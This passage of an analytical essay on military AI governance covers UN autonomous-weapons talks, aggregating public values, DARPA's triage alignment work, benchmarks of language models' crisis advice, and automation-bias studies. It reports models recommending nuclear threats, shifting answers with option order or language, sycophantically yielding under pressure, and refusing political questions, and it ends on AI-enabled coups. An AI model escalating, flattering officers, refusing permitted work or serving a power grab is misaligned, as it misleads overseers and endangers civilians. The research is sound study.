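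The United States has hardened its position. It neither opposed nor abstained on the 2023 and 2024 resolutions in the full Assembly. In October 2026 it voted against a resolution, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, 2026). The United States prefers non-binding guidelines and proposed taking five years to write them. Russia has opposed the resolutions throughout and calls talks on restrictions premature.

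China's position is less clear. It abstained in 2023, 2024 and 2026, and says it would favour a binding instrument "when the conditions have matured". In Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this calculated ambiguity. China risks little by taking this position while other powers block a treaty.

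India chaired the convention's first expert group on these weapons in 2017. It voted against the 2023 resolution, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), but abstained the following year and was not among the five opponents in October 2026. In June its ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, told a UN meeting that responsibility for using force "cannot be transferred to machines". He also said that talks should respect "operational realities" and that future rules should give developing countries fair access to AI, as NDTV's *Decisions On Use of Force "Cannot Be Transferred to Machines"* reports.

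Reports conflict on the positions of France and Germany. IBTimes UK lists both among at least 50 countries seeking a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report by Antena 3 based on the Guardian's coverage, lists them among the arms developers that preferred a non-binding agreement.

### Who is missing from the room

More than 60 of the UN's 193 members are not parties to the convention. Most of them are in Africa, the Middle East, South-East Asia and the Pacific, and they include Yemen and Syria, where foreign powers have used armed drones for years. The conference excluded several non-parties from its negotiations, and on the last day Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair in protest, according to Antena 3. Stop Killer Robots complained that campaigners and observers were also kept out of many discussions.

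In September 2026 Algeria, speaking for African governments, called for binding rules, and Brazil did the same for 47 states. But none of the seven countries behind the formal proposal in Geneva was in Africa, Asia or the Middle East.

Campaigners see the General Assembly as an alternative because it is open to every UN member. But only 96 countries, about half the membership, sent officials to the Assembly's first meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2025 (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Being allowed to attend helps a small mission less if its few diplomats have to cover every subject on the UN's agenda.

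States could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as they did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. This would avoid the consensus rule, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined. The United States, Russia and Israel never joined the cluster munitions treaty. A strong treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise give the least protection to the civilians most likely to face those countries' weapons.

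### A state's duty to its own citizens

Opponents argue that a state owes its first duty to its own citizens, who pay for the army, serve in it, and agreed to be governed partly in return for protection. In their view, a defence minister who let an attacker through to spare foreigners a small risk would betray those citizens. They hold that foreign civilians are entitled to the protection of the law but not to a say in the decision.

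This is a strong reason for partiality, but it has limits. Parents may feed their own child before a neighbour's, but that doesn't entitle them to run over the neighbour's child to get their own to school on time. Favouring one's own people is easier to justify when deciding whom to help than when deciding whom to put at risk of a mistaken attack. In the cut-off example, a government might defend giving less weight to the harm to a wrongly identified foreigner than to the same harm to a citizen, but it could not defend giving it no weight, because that would make any number of foreign deaths acceptable.

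A second objection is that no state can give an adversary a veto over its defence. A hostile government would ask for limits that suited its own forces, and if it learned exactly how cautious a targeting system was, it could put its launchers beside schools. These risks rule out a veto and much advance disclosure, but officials can still listen to the people targeted or watched without letting them decide. The consensus rule at arms talks in Geneva already gives adversaries vetoes over each other, and so far it has mainly helped states that want fewer limits on their weapons.

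Opponents can also doubt that governments at the UN speak for the people at risk. North Korea's delegation votes on behalf of people who cannot remove their rulers, and a country of 10,000 people has the same vote as India. The doubt also applies to democracies, since the US government opposes a binding treaty that 74% of Americans favoured in the Maryland survey. The 163 votes are therefore a poor measure of world opinion, but that is a reason to find more direct ways to hear from the people affected rather than to ignore them.

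### Remedies short of a vote

Armed forces could publish records of the civilian harm they cause and let people abroad report cases to them. Outside reporting helped correct the record after a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in August 2021. The Pentagon defended the strike and admitted it was a mistake only after journalists had reconstructed the targeted driver's day and spoken to his family and colleagues. People made that mistake, but AI makes such corrections more important because an uncorrected mistake can become training data. If reports also recorded whether software had proposed the target, and with what confidence score, investigators could see whether errors cluster in one region or around one kind of vehicle.

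Compensation helps victims and makes mistakes cost the agency money. If the agency with the ranking tool had to pay $500 to every innocent person it investigated, the lower cut-off would cost another $900,000, or $30,000 for each extra threat found. Managers would have to defend that cost in a budget and might look harder for the cause of the mistaken flags. But a rich state might pay without trying to reduce its mistakes, and payment for a death in a poor country may be too small to change anyone's behaviour.

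Independent investigators can check a military's account of its own conduct, which matters because a military has a motive to undercount its mistakes. They need to visit the site and interview survivors, and for an AI system they also need its logs. Often one side in the conflict controls the site and the other controls the logs, and either can refuse access. Because investigators arrive after the strike, they help future civilians more than those it harmed.

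Consulting a diaspora is the only one of these remedies that can catch an error before anyone is hurt. People who grew up in the region could tell a developer what farmers carry or what funeral notices contain, without revealing any planned operation. They may also be easier to reach than people in a war zone. But they may have left decades ago, come mostly from one class or sect, or want their old government overthrown, as did some Iraqi exiles who lobbied hard for the 2003 invasion. Contact with a security agency can also frighten people whose relatives still live under the government the agency is watching. An agency would do better to rely on emigrants for facts about daily life than for advice on whether to attack.

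## Can conflicting values be combined in one system?

Suppose a government decides that several of these groups should influence a military planning system. It asks three groups of equal size what the system should protect first when it cannot protect everything: civilians near a target, the government's own troops, or the privacy of people whose phone records might show where the enemy is.

| | First | Second | Third |
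|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Civilians | Own troops | Privacy |
| Group 2 | Own troops | Privacy | Civilians |
| Group 3 | Privacy | Civilians | Own troops |

A two-to-one majority ranks civilians above troops (groups 1 and 3), troops above privacy (groups 1 and 2), and privacy above civilians (groups 2 and 3). Every priority loses to another, so majority voting doesn't produce a consistent ranking, even though each group has one.

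A developer who needs an answer could hold two votes in a row, but then the order would decide the result. If the first vote is between civilians and troops, civilians win and then lose to privacy. If it is between troops and privacy, civilians win in the end, and if it is between privacy and civilians, troops do. Whoever sets the order can pick any of the three outcomes and truthfully say that a majority voted for it. A points system doesn't help, because if each group gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, every priority gets three points.

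### What Arrow's theorem proves

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that the problem goes beyond majority voting. In its modern form, his theorem covers rules that turn any combination of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent collective ranking. Two conditions seem reasonable for such a rule. If everybody ranks X above Y, the collective ranking should too, and the collective order of X and Y should depend only on how people order those two. The theorem shows that the only rules that meet both conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's ranking always prevails.

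The theorem still leaves several ways to combine conflicting values. It applies to rules that must work for every possible combination of rankings, and in many real populations majority preferences don't form a cycle. If people disagree about a single number and each prefers answers closer to their own, the median answer beats every other in a majority vote. The cut-off for the ranking tool might be such a number.

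Arrow also assumed that people only rank the options, without saying how strongly they prefer one to another. Group 3 might care intensely about privacy while group 1 barely distinguishes between its first two choices, and a rule that counted intensity could break the tie. But someone would have to find a common scale for intensity, and people who knew the rule would have a reason to exaggerate. Finally, a government can give up one of the conditions. Points systems give up the second, so removing an option that had no chance of winning can change which of the others wins.

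The theorem proves that every method of combining rankings lacks some property people would like it to have, not that conflicting values can't be combined. The designer has to choose which property to give up, and that choice is also a value judgement.

### Averages that nobody holds

Averaging avoids cycles, but it can hide disagreement and produce a value nobody holds. Suppose half the public would accept no expected civilian deaths in a strike and the other half would accept ten. The mean is five. The first half thinks a strike likely to kill five bystanders is wrong, and the second thinks a limit of five lets important targets escape. The mean would also be five if everyone chose five, so a system that stores only the mean loses the difference between agreement and deep division.

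Five might still be a decent compromise. Legislators often split the difference, and both halves might accept five to end the argument. But they would have to agree to it, and averaging imposes it whether or not they do.

Ordinary chatbot training can hide disagreement among raters in a similar way. Developers often turn raters' choices between pairs of answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers an answer with score *a* to one with score *b* is *e^a* / (*e^a* + *e^b*). If half the raters prefer a cautious answer and half an aggressive one, the two answers get equal scores, as if every rater had been indifferent. If 60% prefer the cautious answer, its score is only about 0.4 higher. But developers train the model to produce high-scoring answers, so it may give the cautious answer nearly every time, leaving the other 40% with no influence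 over what it does.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

One alternative is to collect written principles from the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) did this with 1,002 American adults. The research team came mainly from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. The sample reflected the population by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, which the survey company's tools couldn't track. The team also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI.

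Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements about how an AI chatbot should behave. After removing duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, the team had 275 statements.

The team's method for choosing among the statements gives some protection to minorities. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they voted. For each statement, the team estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares. Suppose 65% of participants belong to the larger group. A statement that 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one support has about 86% support overall, as does a statement that 86% of each group supports. But the first scores 0.67 and the second 0.74, so only the second would pass the cut-off of about 0.72. The team chose that cut-off to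 get 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution at the time.

The team reworded the chosen statements as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". In training, the model judges which of two possible answers better fits these instructions and learns to favour it. They trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
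|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
| Match with Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | 2 to 3 points higher |

Human raters noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless the two models were, so public input hardly reduced performance, and it seems to have reduced bias. The result in the last row is more surprising, because the model that followed the public's principles reflected the public's opinions slightly less well. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to answer political questions more often, probably since participants had asked for impartiality. What people want from an AI system can evidently differ from their own opinions.

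The method works best where people already agree, as the participants mostly did. Suppose the statement "Protect our own troops before foreign civilians" had 80% support in the larger group and 30% in the smaller one. About 62% of people overall would support it, but it would score only 0.24 and be left out of the constitution. The opposite statement would probably fail too, and the constitution would then contain nothing about whom to protect first, the most important question for a targeting system.

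Even principles that everyone accepts can conflict. Most people would probably agree that an AI system should protect civilians, and that it should protect their own country's soldiers. Huang and colleagues chose each principle independently and left trade-offs to the model. They concede that choosing principles properly "will need much more human input and care".

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a step towards more democratic AI, but also as a kind of majority rule. The second description is only partly right, since the scoring would reject the statement about troops despite its majority support. But the scoring protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a separate opinion group. With just two groups, members of a small community under surveillance would probably be spread across both and outnumbered in each.

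It is also hard to know whether a model follows its constitution. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that how closely such a model follows any specific principle still needed investigation.

### Copying a trusted medic

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme called In the Moment that tries to match an AI system to a particular person's values rather than combine many people's. It began with battlefield triage, the decision about whom to treat first. DARPA (2022) planned to put difficult scenarios to "trusted humans", record how their priorities varied, and see where an algorithm's answers fell within that range. DARPA (2023) chose the software company Kitware and the research institute Parallax to build the systems, and another contractor, CACI, to evaluate them. Specialists in ethics and law were to advise throughout.

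In an early version of this approach, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) drew partly on interviews with triage experts to identify six attributes on which decision-makers differ, as reported in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*. The attributes included fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert", the tendency to favour patients who have behaved well. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 scenarios and labelled each option as high or low on an attribute. The researchers then described the attribute to a language model, told it which level to aim for, and counted how often it chose the matching option.

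Without instructions, Llama 2 13B chose the option that matched a high setting 49% of the time and a low setting 51% of the time. With instructions and a voting procedure that combined ten answers, those rates rose to 83% and 86%. Falcon 7B got worse at matching high settings, falling from 61% to 47%. These models were small even at the time, and some attributes had very few scenarios (three for following protocol).

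*ALIGN* (2025) gives an example in which changing a setting changes a model's decision. A thief and a person who tried to stop him are both injured, the thief more seriously. The unadjusted model treats the thief first because of his injuries. When the moral desert setting is high, the model treats the other person first because he has more "moral merit".

Later tests used real military medical staff. The evaluation team, McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, recruited 75 people, mostly combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and an army division in Hawaii, and reported results for 64. The team measured four attributes:

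- *merit focus*: how far someone favours patients who were not to blame for the situation;
- *affiliation focus*: how far someone favours patients from their own unit;
- *personal safety*: how far someone protects themselves while treating others;
- *search or stay*: whether someone looks for more casualties or keeps treating the current ones.

Each participant then saw decisions by an unadjusted AI system and by systems set to resemble the participant closely or hardly at all. When they had to choose between the closely matched system and the unadjusted one, participants preferred to delegate to the matched system 85% of the time. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, 85% was the programme's target for its second phase, up from 60% in the first.

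The link between similarity and trust was much weaker, with a correlation of 0.22 to 0.23, so similarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. The two results are compatible because a forced choice can reveal even a slight preference. Britain ran related trials in October 2025, in which medics reviewed the decisions of a supposed lead medic and learned only afterwards that an AI had made them. The UK government's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes the method but gives no results.

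In the Moment shows that a model can imitate one person's priorities fairly well. It avoids the voting cycle by making that person what Arrow called a dictator, and patients do not help set the priorities the model imitates. A close match also doesn't make the decisions right. The model could reproduce a medic's strong preference for his own unit, which could break the law because the Geneva Conventions allow only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment.

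The system also has to handle conflicts within one person's values. In Kitware's version, a language model scores each option on every attribute, and a formula picks the option closest to the target. If one option is close to the target on merit but far from it on personal safety, and another is the reverse, the result depends on how much weight each attribute gets. Kitware has added software that predicts which attributes are relevant to each case, so in effect the software makes part of the value judgement. This will matter more in the second phase, which began in April 2025. That phase extends the work to cyber defence and aims at delegation without a human in the loop.

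### Keeping the disagreement visible

Researchers in pluralistic alignment try to preserve disagreement instead of averaging it. They work on three kinds of model: those that describe the range of reasonable answers, those that take on a particular viewpoint on request (as in DARPA's programme), and those that vary their answers in proportion to the views people hold. The third kind would be disturbing in a targeting system. If the public were evenly split between limits of zero and ten civilian deaths, the system would apply each limit to about half of all strikes, and which civilians got the stricter protection would depend on chance.

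Jury learning is a related method for tasks where people label data. The developer trains a model to predict how each rater would judge an item, then chooses a jury of raters for the task. The model predicts each juror's vote and can report the split as well as the verdict. Suppose the agency with the ranking tool wants to know whether a message is a threat or a song lyric. Suppose also that about 80% of raters from the watched community would recognise the lyric, but only 30% of other raters would. On a jury of 12 with one member from the community, about four jurors would call it a lyric, and the tool would treat the message as a threat. With six members from the community, about seven would call it a lyric, and the verdict would change.

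This improves on a single score because a supervisor can see that the first jury split eight to four and ask why. It also makes the choice of raters explicit, which is useful because raters from different backgrounds judge the same material differently. But somebody still has to choose the jury, and that choice can determine the outcome.

The evidence that models can represent diverse values well is mixed. *VITAL* tested eight language models on thousands of questions about health, where culture and religion affect people's views, and found that existing pluralistic techniques fell short. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a range of outputs isn't enough, because a model's behavior in conversation also matters. If an officer insists that a strike is proportionate, the model should be able to maintain a different assessment under pressure. If it changes its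 answer, the officer should be able to tell whether it did so for a reason or only to please.

Showing disagreement helps most when people have time to deal with it. A planning staff writing rules for a campaign can spend a week discussing three conflicting assessments of civilian harm. An officer who approves a target every minute or two only has time to decide whether to strike.

### What general models already favour

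An AI system has a set of values even if the government using it doesn't choose them. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios. The researchers, from CSIS and the data company Scale AI, varied the countries in the scenarios to produce more than 66,000 questions. In one scenario, a country has declared a border treaty void and must either accept the existing border or rush troops into the disputed area.

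The models differed most over escalation and intervention. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. There was no answer key, so the results show the models' tendencies but not which model gave better advice.

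Developers have since replaced all seven models, but the differences remain. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 nuclear scenarios. The researchers asked every version of every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended threats rather than use. Gemini was the most likely to recommend no escalation (58%) but also the most likely to recommend nuclear use (1.9%), so a single scale from cautious to aggressive describes it badly.

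The leanings also depended on which country the model was advising. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. For three models, the rate rose when the researchers added sentences describing a threat to the state's survival and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response. When the researchers asked a crisis question five times with the options in different orders, the model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of prompts. An officer who asks once may therefore mistake a partly random answer for one the model would give consistently.

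Even the language of a prompt can change what a model recommends. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) had nine models play a game between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons, and varied only the language of the prompt. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. It is hard to think of values that would justify this difference.

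Models may also share a tendency that many people would reject. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models led opposing states through simulated nuclear crises. They readily made nuclear threats but differed sharply in their willingness to carry them out. When they were losing, none chose even a symbolic concession. Citizens who would rather back down than risk nuclear war would have found no model that acted on their view.

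None of these tests shows what the models would do in real staff work, where officers ask follow-up questions and add classified facts. But they suggest that switching suppliers could change the advice a headquarters gets without anyone deciding to change it. A military that uses one model everywhere also repeats that model's leanings everywhere. Lazar made a similar point about credit scores. Being refused by one bank may matter little, but if every bank uses the same algorithm, a person it misjudges has no other bank to try.

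### Whether the choice needs democratic authority

These methods can describe people's values, copy them or show where they conflict, but critics argue that none of them gives anyone the right to decide which value prevails. Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) write in *Trustworthy AI and Democracy* that causal evidence "cannot determine which objectives or trade-offs are legitimate", and they want democratic authorisation of a system's objectives. Their framework leaves out military uses, but their reasoning applies to those too, as it did to the ranking tool's cut-off.

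Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, adds that overseers can't hold anyone accountable for a government decision if they can't understand it or tell who made it. When a model learned a trade-off in training and no official wrote it down, overseers can do neither. Caputo would require agencies to keep a dossier on each AI system, and would treat some updates as changes to the rule the system applies, which would require a new public process. Replacing a model that recommends nuclear options 8% of the time with one that recommends them 23% of the time looks like such a change. But US law exempts military functions from the ordinary public process for making rules, so Congress would have to extend Caputo's proposal to the Pentagon.

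One reply is that Arrow's theorem applies to democratic bodies too. This is true. If the three groups at the start of this section were equal parties in a parliament, their votes would form the same cycle and the person who set the agenda would choose the winner, so democratic authority doesn't make the result any less arbitrary. But the public would know who set the agenda and could vote them out, whereas it can't identify or change a weight inside a model.

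Another argument is that a fair procedure has some authority of its own. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people who disagree about principles may still accept the result of a process that favours nobody. Their participants could all vote and propose statements on equal terms. But other Americans hadn't authorised those 1,002 people to speak for them, and the team decided what to do with the answers. The result would have more authority if a legislature had ordered the exercise, or if a minister had publicly adopted the constitution and answered for it.

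*When Disagreement Matters* examines what happens to disagreements of this kind in four national security cases: SpaceX's Starlink service in Ukraine, the Pentagon's Project Maven, Apple's refusal to unlock a phone for the FBI, and the recent disputes over AI contracts. The conflict reached a forum with the authority to settle it in only one case. In the others, a company exercised a private veto, an institution absorbed the dissent, or the limits on a system's use didn't bind the people using it.

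The critics are right that no technique can supply this authority, but the techniques are still useful. A legislature needs someone to state a trade-off before it can sensibly authorise it, and someone to measure what the system does before it can tell whether its decision had any effect. In the Moment, for example, turned vague priorities into settings that an official could approve or reject.

### Testing a public-input model on defence work

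Huang and colleagues didn't test their two models on anything resembling defence work. Doing so would settle much of the technical question.

The study would first ask a representative sample of the public, with extra members from the communities most affected, to choose between conflicting principles. One question might be whether they would accept a higher risk to their own soldiers to cut the expected civilian deaths in a strike from ten to five. The researchers would then train one copy of a model on the public's answers and another copy in the usual way, and give both the same tasks, such as summarising intelligence files, proposing options in a crisis and ranking casualties for treatment. They would repeat each question with the options shuffled, as Jensen and colleagues did, and keep some of the public's choices out of training to use as a test.

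Analysts who didn't know which model was which would count factual errors and refusals. Refusals matter because the public-input model of 2024 declined more political questions than the model it was compared with, and fear that models would refuse military work helped the Pentagon win in the D.C. Circuit. The researchers would also measure how often each model made the same choice as the public in cases kept out of training, overall and for each group.

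If the public-input model matched the public's choices clearly more often than the ordinary model and made no more errors, officials could no longer object that public values are too vague to build into a military system or would make it perform worse. If it matched them no more often, public input would have changed the model's wording but not its recommendations. Some of those choices might form a cycle like the one between civilians, troops and privacy. Neither model would then have a majority view to match, and an official would have to choose the priority and defend it.

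## Does the person at the controls really decide?

An official can choose a priority and defend it in public, but this achieves little if the people who apply it approve whatever the system recommends. No matter whose values should prevail, somebody must be able to compare the system's output with those values and reject it. In experiments, people are often willing to reject the output. Reports from real operations are less reassuring and much harder to verify.

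### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias can lead an operator to follow bad advice, or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. An investigator using the ranking tool might open a file on a harmless person because of a high score, or ignore a good tip about someone because of a low one.

In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people on friendly aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame both machine and human failures, including an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

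People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting advice that is better than their own judgement, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Simply telling operators to be more sceptical may therefore replace one kind of fatal error with the other.

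### The aircraft experiment

Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who saw continuity in Trump's 2026 directive, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Participants used features such as the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, each partly hidden, with a limit of seven or ten seconds per aircraft.

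In most rounds, a supposed teammate then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The teammate was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and either had received "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random. These variations gave eight conditions, and in a ninth, participants received no advice.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time when they had the chance. Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. The researchers think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do, and that more knowledge corrects this. If so,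 a short introductory course might make an analyst more likely to defer to AI.

The curve measures reliance rather than error, because it includes people who changed a wrong answer to a right one. The evidence at the top of the scale is also thin, because only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. People who were better at the task itself changed their answers less often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right did so 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

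The experiment may understate the problem in one respect. About half the advice was wrong, but an agency would only buy a tool that was usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate. An analyst who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row has less reason to check the next one.

### Cadets and serving personnel

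In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against what they saw, cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

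This is encouraging, and training is a plausible explanation. But West Point also selects its students, and the public had taken the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because, judging by the number of trials, it appears to include cases in which the participant was already right and had nothing to change.

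The most realistic study used a replica of an AI system used in actual military targeting. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky of the University of Haifa, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of civilian harm. The difference disappeared when the researchers supplied more detail about the information behind the recommendation. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

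The result counts against the assumption that soldiers will approve anything a computer suggests. It doesn't show that they can tell a good recommendation from a bad one, because they could be warier of AI than of a colleague and still approve many mistakes from both. Explanations made participants more willing to approve strikes, which is good only if the targets were correct. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the paper also found that participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, requiring human approval also lets the approver's anger affect the decision.

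In an Australian experiment, AI made no detectable difference to officer cadets' decisions. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 cadets videos of a stranger approaching friendly troops and asked them to decide whether to fire a remote-controlled gun. Some videos had labels that imitated image-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. The cadets apparently relied on what they saw rather than on the labels. With only 81 participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

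The cadets could see for themselves whether the stranger was holding a rifle or a camera. Someone reviewing a name that software picked out from phone records can check the software's conclusion only by going back to the records. People may resist a label that contradicts what they see but accept a score they cannot quickly check.

All of these studies simulated the AI's advice, so they provide little evidence of how staff use current language models. The US Army has tried such models in planning exercises, but *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) calls their true effect on human decision-making "unexplored". *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) found that one system, Donovan, lacked computational and geospatial reasoning. A planner who didn't know this might accept a fluent plan that sent a convoy down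 an impossible route.

### What +972 Magazine reported about Lavender

The best-known account of AI targeting in war appeared in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, which is run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender that the military had used in Gaza since the Hamas attack of October 2023.

They said Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It had learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and looked for those characteristics in everyone else. Changing phones frequently or being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's score. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said the number kept changing because it depended on where the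 military set the bar for counting someone as a Hamas operative.

The officers said intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were correct. The military then let officers rely on the list without examining the data behind each name. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, and according to the report, the check was mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said the military permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander.

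The Israeli military denied that it uses an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said that analysts must examine each target independently, and that it does not carry out strikes expected to cause excessive civilian harm. An article in JUSTICE, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, says that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force, which is consistent with the officers' account because a commander can make that decision in 20 seconds.

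Some of this is supported by more than unnamed sources. The military confirms that Lavender exists. In a public talk in 2023, a senior officer in its signals intelligence unit described using machine learning to find militants in Gaza in 2021, though he stressed that people made the decisions. His account is hard to reconcile with a complete denial that the military uses such methods. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on the first day of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. Its reporters had seen military records and interviewed soldiers, and the military acknowledged that its rules had changed.

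The 10% error rate and the 20-second figure still depend on the unnamed officers' accounts. The officers had good reasons to stay anonymous, and several described their own conduct, which makes it less likely that they invented their accounts. But outsiders can't examine the sample behind the error rate, and they don't know whether 20 seconds was typical or which other checks came before and after. Citing later Washington Post reporting, Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

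If they are right, the operators' psychology matters less than the commanders' rules. An officer who follows an instruction to treat the list as reliable isn't showing automation bias, even if the list is full of errors. This may explain why soldiers in the Israeli experiment distrusted the AI while the officers in +972's account approved its suggestions. The experiment measured what people do when they are free to choose, but an army can tell its soldiers how much to trust a machine, how many targets it wants and how soon.

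### Twenty seconds or twenty minutes

The time available for each name limits what a reviewer can do, however conscientious that person is.

| | 20 seconds per name | 20 minutes per name |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 names | 5.6 hours | 333 hours |
| Eight-hour days for one reviewer | Less than 1 | About 42 |
| 37,000 names | 206 hours | 12,333 hours |

Twenty seconds is enough to read a name, an age and a score. In 20 minutes, a reviewer could look at where the score came from, listen to a recording or notice that the phone used to belong to somebody else. An army that wanted the longer review could have 42 reviewers give 1,000 names 20 minutes each in a single working day.

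Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 names are wrong, and that the short check catches 5 of them and the long one catches 80. The long check takes 328 more hours and prevents 75 more mistaken identifications, or one for about every four and a half hours. An army that chooses the short check has in effect decided that avoiding a mistaken strike isn't worth that much of an analyst's time. A commander could answer that analysts are scarce, and that a militant who stays alive during the review may kill somebody. That risk is a serious reason for haste when a rocket crew is preparing to fire, but a much weaker one when the target is a junior member asleep at home.

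Careful review also doesn't limit the number of targets. Shereshevsky considers a large increase in targets a greater risk than automation bias, though he presents the argument as theoretical. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find more targets. In his illustration, human analysts identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system produces 50 a day, or over 18,000 a year. Reviewers might judge every target correctly, and the war could still become far more destructive without anyone deciding that it should. He suggests presuming an AI-assisted strike unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold.

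### Soldiers as a dispersed check

People in the chain of command can also refuse an order because they think it is wrong. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone seeking to seize power illegally has always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems can do the work of these people, a leader may no longer need their consent.

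Soldiers drawn from society represent it in this respect. They have relatives in the crowd they might have to fire on, and they share many of its beliefs about what a government may do. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, members of the security forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

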